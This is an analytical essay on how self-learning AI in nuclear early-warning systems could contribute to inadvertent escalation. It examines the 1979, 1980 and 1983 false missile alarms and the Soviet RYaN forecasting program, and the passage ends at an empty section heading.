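# Self-learning AI, nuclear weapons on high alert, and the risk of inadvertent escalation

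## High alert, early warning and systems that learn

Nuclear weapons on high alert can leave their launchers within minutes of an order. Russia and the United States hold nearly all of them. Each has built a network of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links so that a national leader can learn of an attack in time to respond and can get orders to the forces. Specialists call this network nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Both superpowers automated parts of it during the Cold War. Software that engineers build by fitting it to data, instead of writing out its rules, is newer. Militaries want it for sorting sensor readings, forecasting an adversary's moves and advising commanders.

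Critics fear that self-learning AI could help start a nuclear war that nobody intended. There is no public record of a learning system causing a nuclear crisis, so the fear is based on older accidents, experiments and reasoning about how the parts of a warning system work together. It is also based on ambiguous terms. Writers use "high alert", "inadvertent" and above all "self-learning" to mean different things, and much of the disagreement goes away once these terms are defined.

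### From a rocket's heat to a leader's decision

A ballistic missile burns its engines only for the first few minutes of flight, and infrared satellites detect the heat. The missile then coasts through space, and ground radars detect it some minutes later, when it climbs above their horizon. Radar can check the satellite readings because the two work on different physical principles. Sunlight on high cloud can resemble a rocket plume in infrared, but it produces no radar echo. Operators compare the readings, judge whether real missiles are in flight, and estimate how many there are and where they will land.

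*Prove It Before You Use It*, by Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), describes the emergency conference that follows in the United States. Once the data point to an attack with medium or high confidence, officers alert the White House, and the president and advisers go through the options. The president then decides alone. France and Russia also give a single leader this authority, according to a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper on military AI and nuclear escalation by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. In China, the order may need the approval of a collective body.

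All of this has to happen during the missile's flight, which takes about 30 minutes for a land-based missile travelling between Russia and the United States. According to Falcone and colleagues, American planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left at most 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. The leader's decision time is whatever remains after the first three steps. There is no fixed public figure for this because it depends on how long the operators debate and how quickly someone can get the president to a telephone.

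Missiles launched from submarines can leave even less time to respond. Public estimates of the flight time for a missile fired from fairly near its target are usually ten or fifteen minutes, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have destroyed the White House in six or eight. If the missile takes eight minutes to arrive and the launch sequence takes five, three minutes are left for everything else. The silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming are farther from the sea than Washington is, so a strike of this kind threatens the person who gives the launch order before it threatens the missiles. SIPRI notes that short flight times between India and Pakistan, which are neighbours, also reduce the time available.

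Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. American documents usually call it "launch under attack". The United States adopted the posture for its Minuteman land-based missiles in 1979 and extended it to submarine missiles in the 1980s. The posture does not require a president to launch. Falcone and colleagues argue that having the option still puts pressure on the president, who knows that letting the minutes run out is also a choice.

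### Who keeps weapons on high alert

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for SIPRI's yearbook, that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 of these were with missiles and aircraft in operational service. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, all of them on ballistic missiles. Russia and the United States owned nearly all of these, and France and Britain kept smaller numbers. The estimates come from open sources and have become harder to check because the New START treaty, which required Russia and the United States to declare their deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

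High alert and launch on warning are different, though writers often confuse them. A French or British submarine on patrol can fire at short notice, but its crew has little reason to hurry because an attacker will struggle to find the boat. SIPRI names France as a state without a launch-on-warning policy or capability. The pressure to launch quickly comes from missiles in silos, whose positions every adversary knows. One incoming missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten as many as ten silos, so a government that waits may lose a large part of its force to a small part of the enemy's. Moscow and Washington have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on alert. Falcone and colleagues dispute the premise, citing simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a first strike.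 This result matters for de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes that lengthen the time needed to launch.

China's position is changing. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles. But the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025 and quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, says China "probably made progress" during 2024 towards what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike capability, which is similar to launch on warning. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the assessment that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 silos with solid-fuelled DF-31-class missiles "very likely intended" for early warning counterstrike. China also launched two more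 early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Such satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, according to the Pentagon passages in The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*.

That is one government's assessment of a rival, and it is heavily hedged. When reporters asked about it, China's foreign ministry spokesman did not address the details and accused Washington of looking for a "pretext" to upgrade its own forces, The Edge Singapore reported. Kristensen and Korda are more cautious than the Pentagon about whether the new silos contain nuclear warheads, which they consider possible but unconfirmed. They think China may have had up to 34 warheads with operational forces in January 2026, and they describe its early-warning system as still under development.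 The public evidence therefore supports the claim that China is assembling the equipment for launch on warning, but it does not show that Chinese leaders have adopted the practice. The promise of no first use would not settle the matter either, because a state could regard launching on warning as retaliation, even though it would have used nuclear weapons first if the warning were false.

### Inadvertent, accidental and unauthorized

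Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea of inadvertent escalation in the 1980s and expanded it into a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). His main example was a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union in which Western navies hunted Soviet submarines in northern waters. The navies might be trying to protect Atlantic shipping, but their campaign would also endanger the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders might then conclude that the West had begun to destroy their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government in that position has a motive to use its weapons before it loses them. The war escalates even though every weapon works and every officer follows orders, because a deliberate act by one side has an effect on the other that nobody foresaw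 or intended.

Posen traced the danger to three sources: the security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another; military organizations' preference for offensive operations; and the confusion of war. In a 2022 article on inadvertent escalation, James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, examined how AI affects each of them.

This mechanism remains a risk today. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases, some of which analysts believe have nuclear missions. Kristensen and Korda report that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional, and it remained conventional. SIPRI expects AI to worsen this kind of problem by improving the search for mobile launchers and submarines, which could persuade a state that its deterrent is no longer safe. It expects large and varied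 arsenals to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more exposed.

An accidental launch results from a technical fault or human error. The clearest recent example involved a conventional missile, an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that India fired into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022. India later dismissed three air force officers. An unauthorized launch is a deliberate act by someone without the right to order it. None has occurred with a nuclear weapon, but according to one crew member, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, before others aboard calmed him down. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow and American warships were harassing it.

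SIPRI groups mistaken and unauthorized acts together as accidental escalation. A false alarm, a warning of attack when no attack is under way, can lead to either accidental or inadvertent escalation. If a leader orders a launch because of a faulty reading, the escalation is accidental, because a technical fault started the war even though the order was deliberate. If the leader only sends bombers to dispersal fields and submarines to sea, and the other side takes this for preparation to strike, the false alarm has produced inadvertent escalation in Posen's sense. This second kind begins without a launch order, and a warning system could contribute to it without anyone being able to identify afterwards when it failed.

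### What "learning" means

Suppose engineers want software that sorts infrared flashes into missile launches and everything else. They could write rules: if the flash lasts longer than so many seconds and moves in such a way, report a launch. Or they could train a model. The model is a formula with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written together as θ. The engineers run recorded flashes through it, compare its outputs with the correct labels, and compute a single number for how wrong it was, the loss L(θ). Then they shift every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

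θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, and η sets the step size. After many repetitions, the outputs mostly match the labels. Finally, the engineers test the model on flashes they held back from training.

The method depends on examples, and missile warning has few of them. States rarely launch missiles, and nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. Engineers therefore have to simulate much of the data, and the simulations are only as good as the intelligence they are based on. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a model trained heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles that then misclassifies a new North Korean one. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data in use distribution shift, and trained models can be surprisingly sensitive to it. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial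 Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, describes how one or two stray pixels on the screen caused a system that had consistently won at Atari games to fail, and how some of the best image classifiers failed when someone rotated the object in the picture. These results are old and current models are far more robust, but nobody can confirm that they would be robust against a kind of attack that has never happened.

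The rarity of real attacks causes a second problem, which better engineering can reduce but not remove. Suppose a detector catches every real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, which is far too pessimistic. Over that period the detector would produce about ten false alarms and one true one, so about ten in eleven alarms would be false. Even if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, about half of the alarms would still be false. This is why warning centres want a second, independent sensor, and why a high accuracy figure for a warning model means little without its false-alarm rate.

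The debate involves four kinds of software, which differ in how they can change after installation. Hand-written rules stay the same until a programmer edits them, and an investigator can read them line by line. A frozen model is produced by training, but its parameters do not change once it is in use, so the version in use is the one the testers examined. However, nobody can read its reasons off its parameters. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, contrasts rule-based systems, whose decisions anyone can reproduce, with neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain and may not be reproducible. The contrast is fair about explanation but too broad about reproducibility, since engineers can set up a frozen network to give the same output for the same input every time.

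With periodic retraining, engineers collect new data, train the model again and install a new version every few weeks or months. Each version stays fixed while in use and needs its own tests, because a retrained model can lose an ability that its predecessor had. With learning in use, the parameters change in response to incoming data while the system is on duty, so any test result describes a slightly different system from the one now running. A missile-warning system of this kind would learn almost entirely from days without an attack and from operators' reactions to its own alarms, so it might come to discount real signals. It might also become too ready to raise alarms during a tense month of exercises and missile tests, and an adversary who understood the process could deliberately feed it misleading data.

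In public debate, people often call all of these "self-learning", sometimes even the hand-written rules. Strictly, the term fits only a system that keeps changing in use, either continuously or through frequent automatic retraining. There is no public evidence of such a system in any state's missile warning chain. Kristensen and Korda write that machine learning now contributes to many NC3 systems, and that analysts assume it mainly supports tasks such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to confirm. Participants in a roundtable recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorted the possible uses into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to the direction of forces, and agreed that the risk varies enormously among them. An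 argument about "AI in NC3" therefore means little unless it specifies the use.

Militaries have legitimate reasons for wanting these tools. Rautenbach grants that software could work through far more intelligence than a human analyst, without anger or fear. Messmer thinks that faster analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. If the Pentagon's figures for China are right, the alert reaches a command centre within four minutes, so even instant detection would save less than four minutes. Any larger saving would have to come from the assessment stage, where people now compare the readings and argue about them, and where they have caught false alarms in the past.

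### Four routes to escalation

Each route below is possible with a model that does not learn in use, and some are possible with hand-written rules alone. Learning in use mostly makes the failures harder to anticipate and reconstruct.

The most familiar danger is a wrong warning. The software labels a test launch, a satellite's re-entry or a reflection as an attack, and leaders hear about the attack before they hear the doubts about it. Someone could also cause the error deliberately. Falcone and colleagues describe spoofing, the insertion of false data into a warning system, and suggest that a terrorist group or a smaller state might use it to set two nuclear powers against each other. High alert makes these errors so dangerous because a leader with ten minutes to decide can't wait for an independent check that takes an hour. SIPRI makes the same connection, noting that where states keep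 warheads away from their launchers, there is more time to discover a mistaken assessment before anyone can act on it.

Software can also report events correctly but misinterpret them. SIPRI distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about intentions, which a system has to infer from behaviour. Engineers can check a predicted landing point against thousands of past flights, but they have no comparable record for checking a prediction that a government will attack next week. Messmer adds that there have been few nuclear crises, and that each was shaped by the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so a model trained on other crises may be wrong about the next one. Training data can also introduce bias. Rautenbach's analogy is a recruitment tool that Amazon withdrew after it had learned to favour men from the résumés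 of past successful candidates; a warning model trained by analysts who expect the worst of a country could give extra weight to that country's routine exercises. A false forecast of hostile intent is more insidious than a false missile track because radar cannot refute it and the precautions it prompts may provoke the behaviour it predicted.

The usual answer to both dangers is to keep a human in the loop, so that no action proceeds without a person's approval. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020), Johnson doubts that this is enough. He writes that people are slow to trust a machine at first, but their trust grows with its record and can survive evidence of its errors. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People who share a task with a machine may also pay less attention, much as they do in a group when they expect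 someone else to be watching. Missile warning is especially likely to encourage these habits. A system that reported "no attack" every day would have been right every day since August 9, 1945, and Falcone and colleagues point out that such a record persuades operators that the system is more accurate than it is. Johnson cites experiments in which participants who had been trained about automation bias made fewer errors of certain kinds. But training does not give operators more time, and SIPRI observes that even those who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to examine its output properly when the decision is urgent or the data are complex.

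The remaining route to inadvertent escalation involves the two sides' systems reacting to each other. One state's software might flag unusual submarine movements and recommend dispersing aircraft. The other state's software then detects the dispersal and recommends a higher alert, and the first system treats that alert as confirmation of its warning. Each recommendation may be reasonable given the data available. Johnson worries that when systems work at machine speed, commanders lose the ability to shape this cycle, and that leaders may act with confidence when caution would serve them better. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable said that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slow and constrained. The evidence for this route is thinner than for the others, since no nuclear episode of this kind is on record. Writers on the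 subject often compare it to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Those programs traded without waiting for anyone's approval, whereas under the American launch procedure a president decides whether to order a launch after a warning. The comparison is closer for earlier steps, such as moving aircraft or redirecting surveillance, where an officer may approve a recommendation in seconds and the other side has to guess what the action meant.

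## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers running hand-written rules have already reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Two of the best-documented alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Both led to official inquiries and secret memos that are now public. A Soviet alarm in September 1983 is more famous, but most of the story comes from the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov.

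Ambiguous readings were routine at NORAD. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" in 1979, calls in which duty officers discussed a harmless sensor reading or a change to the sensors. Another 78 dealt with possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69. The next step up was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officers and was held four times in those eighteen months. One followed a radar reading of a spent rocket falling out of orbit, and another a Soviet exercise in which one submarine-launched missile seemed to be heading for the United States. The last step, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but none had ever been held.

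Warnings reached commanders by two routes. Satellites and the newer coastal radars, which looked for missiles launched from submarines, sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a reserve post in Maryland. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and passed the results on. A duty officer at SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, could therefore compare NORAD's results with data directly from some of the sensors.

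### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. NORAD was testing its new computer system, the 427M, with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data had got into the live display. Newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary. Investigators never established how the data had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that they could not reproduce the exact failure.

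NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the alarm, it got a test site outside the mountain that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a White House file containing Defense Secretary Harold Brown's top secret memo to President Jimmy Carter, is the closest thing to an official chronology of the 1979 false alarm. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack as false. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that it did not fit their other data. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected nothing coming from the sea. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first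 alarm. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert.

Some later accounts are more alarming. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown was well placed to know what the bombers had done, and he had little to gain from misleading the president in a secret memo. But he was also vouching for his own department's system, and his memo does not replace the full NORAD investigation.

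### June 1980: a 46-cent component

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message so they could check that the lines were working. It had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In June 1980, a 46-cent integrated circuit in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received different numbers.

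At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, 200 according to the National Security Archive. SAC called NORAD, where the staff saw no missiles because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending out. SAC's bomber and tanker crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, submarine-launched missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screens.

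Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fluctuated in a way that no real attack would produce, and the officers found that they were looking at different attacks. Standing down took longer. According to a declassified chronology published by the National Security Archive, the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position for take-off. Its Pacific counterpart took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

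NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault returned on the afternoon of June 6. SAC's screens showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and crews started their engines again. A White House memo from that day, the National Security Archive's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that this alarm did not reach a threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move. Investigators blamed the circuit. Brown's report said they could not get it to fail again in later tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

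The best-known story about these alarms may date from 1979 or 1980. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another raising the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980. The hour fits June, and 2,200 looks like the result of a circuit replacing zeros with 2s. But 250 does not, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November.

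Assessments of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, and pointed out that starting an engine is many steps away from sending a bomber to its target. GAO thought that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome depended on luck as well as safeguards. He believes officers might have launched the bombers if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment or if relations had been worse. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might react to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction, a defense official would not rule it out. Such a reaction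 would have been inadvertent escalation, and it could have begun even after the Americans had stopped believing the alarm.

The senators also noted an "air of confusion" in the command posts after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people would have recognised a real attack that began during that confusion.

### September 1983: sunlight on cloud

Petrov was on duty on the night of September 26, 1983, at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow where computers analysed satellite data on American missile fields. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) describes how a siren went off shortly after midnight and a panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH". The computer rated the detection as highly reliable. It then reported more launches, five in all, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". According to Messmer, the system had classified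 unusual sunlight passing through clouds as rockets.

Petrov had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack. Neither the radars nor the telescope showed anything, and he knew the satellite system was new. He was not sure, but he telephoned his commanders and told them the alarm was false. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he later explained in an interview quoted in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019).

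The public record gives less precise timing for Petrov's doubts about the 1983 warning than the American chronologies give for doubts about the 1979 and 1980 warnings. Soviet radars would have detected real missiles before they landed, so the lack of radar echoes would have shown within half an hour that the warning was false. It is also unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went and whether any forces reacted to it.

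Accounts differ on what Petrov did and how much depended on it. Messmer writes that he did not report an incoming attack, that his superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol, and that he saved the world from inadvertent escalation. The first claim is compatible with Korducki's version, since Petrov may have reported the alarm but declined to confirm an attack. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of that alarm. Petrov monitored data several levels below the decision-makers, and the system sent launch alerts up the chain automatically. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would have given the launch order after evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

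If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union was not practising launch on warning in 1983, and its procedure gave it time to discover the mistake. That makes a nuclear launch that night much less likely than the popular story suggests. The alarm was still dangerous, because a mistaken preliminary command would have brought Soviet forces closer to launch at a very tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

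### What a learning system might have caught

Of the three false alarms, the Soviet one is the kind that learning software could help most to prevent. Satellites watch the same missile fields every day, so engineers could collect years of recordings of harmless glare, noting the sun's angle and the cloud cover for each flash. A model trained on these recordings could learn when sunlight looks like a rocket. This would help with the old problem of detecting every launch without flooding the staff with irrelevant readings. Hart and Goldwater describe a continuing struggle with that problem on American satellites, whose software compared each flash with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles.

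The Soviet system was new in 1983, however, and its designers may not yet have had a recording of the light that caused the alarm. A model trained afterwards would have learned to discount flashes over American missile fields in that kind of light, but engineers would have had no data from a real salvo to test whether it could still detect one.

The faulty circuit of June 1980 would have been easier for a self-learning model to detect. A model that monitored NORAD's outgoing messages would soon have learned that the missile counts were always zero, so any 2 would have stood out. It might even have caught the smaller version of the same fault on May 28. But a model meant to diagnose such malfunctions would have had little training data, because NORAD staff thought they happened only two or three times a year and nobody had kept records of them. A simpler remedy was a cyclic redundancy check,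 a short number that the sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the message changed on the way. NORAD added such checks after the June alarms, along with a program that traced each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had come in. Hand-written checks like these behave the same way every time, and an engineer can explain exactly what they will catch.

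Learning would have been least useful in November 1979. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, emphasises that the screens showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. People had designed the test data to look like such an attack. A model that had learned about attacks from simulations would have classified this one as a clear example, and training it on more realistic simulations could have increased its confidence. The test was exposed because the sensors had reported no missiles. A model connected to the raw sensor data might have detected the contradiction, but so would a simple rule that flags any displayed missiles that no sensor has reported.

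There has been no real mass attack to train on, so a model has to learn from missile tests and simulations. It can learn from tests what one launch looks like, or a salvo of four, but not how an enemy would space out hundreds of launches or use decoys and jamming, or how the warning network would behave while warheads were destroying parts of it. If a model detects 99% of simulated attacks, that figure measures how well it matches the assumptions of the people who wrote the simulation.

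People share this problem with learning systems. Petrov had never seen a nuclear attack either. His belief that one would involve hundreds of missiles was an assumption from his training, and it would have misled him if the United States had opened with a small strike on Soviet command posts. It would also have made the false alarm of November 1979 look real, because the screens did show hundreds of missiles. Petrov's instinct is therefore not a reliable safeguard. The American officers, however, did not depend on knowing what an attack looks like. In June 1980 they found out by telephone that their screens disagreed. The warning computers were not making that comparison, and a trained classifier could make it only if its designers had connected the necessary inputs.

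Sankaran proposes using the software to look for evidence that an alert is false, rather than to detect attacks faster. Engineers would train it on past false alerts. The idea is appealing because leaders who face a warning need someone to make the case for doubt, and the thousands of harmless readings at NORAD would be useful training data. But every alert in the historical record was false, so a model trained on that record alone could score perfectly by calling every alert false, and its advice would carry no information. To teach it to tell real attacks from false alerts, engineers would have to add examples of real attacks, which would again have to be simulated.

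### When two confirmations count as one

Officers ended both American alarms by checking one source against another. An invented example shows how much such a check is worth, and how shared software could undermine it. Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false attack warning is 1 in 10. Suppose also that each sensor detects 99% of real attacks. The probability that a single warning is genuine is then

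P(attack | warning) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. It may be easier to imagine 10,000 years of operation, with one real attack and about 1,000 false warnings.

If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false warnings, it will confirm about one of the 1,000 false warnings and almost certainly the real attack. That leaves about two confirmed warnings, one of them real, so the probability that a confirmed warning is real rises to about 50%.

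Finally, suppose that a single learned model processes the data from both sensors, and that in half of all false warnings it makes the same mistake with both. About 500 of the 1,000 false warnings are now confirmed, against one real attack, so the probability that a confirmed warning is real falls to about 0.2%. An operator who sees the same two confirmations as before, and still believes they are independent, will overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 250.

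The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and nobody has established how often a shared model would produce joint errors in missile warning. The table shows that even much rarer joint errors would do damage. Its last column repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 100.

| What the operator sees | Chance of a real attack, normal times | Chance of a real attack, crisis |
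|---|---|---|
| One warning | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two warnings, independent | 50% | 99% |
| Two warnings, joint error in 1 of 100 false warnings | 8% | 90% |
| Two warnings, joint error in half of false warnings | 0.2% | 16% |

In a crisis, two independent confirmations would justify near certainty that an attack was under way. If both feeds relied on a shared model that often erred on both, two confirmations would be wrong about five times in six, and leaders would have good reason to fear an attack.

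A warning system can use a learned model without losing independent checks. Engineers could give each sensor its own model, or let one model combine the data while officers keep a separate view of the raw readings. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) recommends checking the software's conclusions against independent sources and using several models trained on different data. The second measure offers less protection if all the models learn about attacks from the same simulator, because they can share its mistakes even though each has seen different examples.

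After June 1980 the Air Force chose the more robust of these arrangements. SAC's duty officer had previously had orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Under the new instructions, in most conditions, he would first compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors. This comparison works only if the direct data reach his screen without passing through the same software as the warning. He also needs enough practice to interpret unprocessed readings and enough time to check them.

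## RYaN, the Soviet program to forecast a surprise attack

While the computers at Cheyenne Mountain and Serpukhov-15 looked for missiles already in flight, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to predict an American nuclear attack days or weeks in advance. It called the effort RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN with the word for "surprise" added. RYaN included a computer model that scored Soviet strength relative to American strength, and a worldwide campaign to collect signs of war preparations.

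Much of the public evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, and from East German files. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government declassified it in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

### A score for Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979, according to the Board. The software used a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but they reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves.

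The model fixed US power at 100 and scored Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, KGB and military leaders would tell the politicians that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks.

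That last claim deserves little weight. The Board itself found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had made contingency plans based on the model, and apparently no military plan depended on it. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly. The Board could not tell how much the results influenced the Politburo, but suspected that a numerical result appealed to its leaders, nearly all of whom had trained as engineers.

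KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, so they treated a falling score as a sign of growing danger. The score did not measure American intentions, and a weak Soviet economy could lower it even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack. The analysts also could not use the score to test their assumption.

The fear of a surprise attack had some basis in fact. Most Soviet missile submarines were in port, and no bombers stood ready for immediate take-off. The Board thought an accurate model would have shown that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. By 1983, new satellites and radars had raised the warning time for American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. But Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II missiles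 due in West Germany that year would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. They had overestimated the missile's range, which was too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

People chose RYaN's elements, and the program recalculated the score as new data came in. It was not machine learning in the modern sense, and there is no public evidence that it adjusted its own weights by comparing its forecasts with events. In principle, an analyst could have traced a fall in the score to the entries that caused it, which is much harder with a trained model.

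### Blood banks and parking lots

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Over the next two years the KGB sent its foreign stations detailed instructions. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a February 1983 telegram that gave the London station seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Its officers had to estimate the stocks in blood banks, locate evacuation sites and shelters, and watch the people who would make nuclear decisions, along with the heads of churches and banks. The Board lists other instructions to collect information on the flow of gold on Wall Street and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

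A KGB catalogue from November 1984 contains 292 indicators, grouped as political, military, intelligence, civil defence or economic. Some concerned activity in the White House parking lot. East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 to some degree. Nate Jones, one of the three commentators in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the full catalogue looks more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky had published. The catalogue included sensible military signs, such as changes in communications, and the watchers had correctly identified the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. The CIA was working on its own list.

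It is unclear how the indicators related to the computer. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who also comments on the files, writes that the KGB and the East Germans do not seem to have ranked their indicators or given them numerical weights. This appears to contradict the American review, which describes 40,000 weighted elements, but Fischer may be describing a checklist for officers on watch, and the review the database behind the score. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) repeats a common version of the story, in which the indicators went into a primitive computer that tried to calculate whether to go to war. The Board writes that agents' reports entered the database, but the public documents do not show a calculation that turned the indicators into a recommendation to attack.

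### How the reports confirmed the fear

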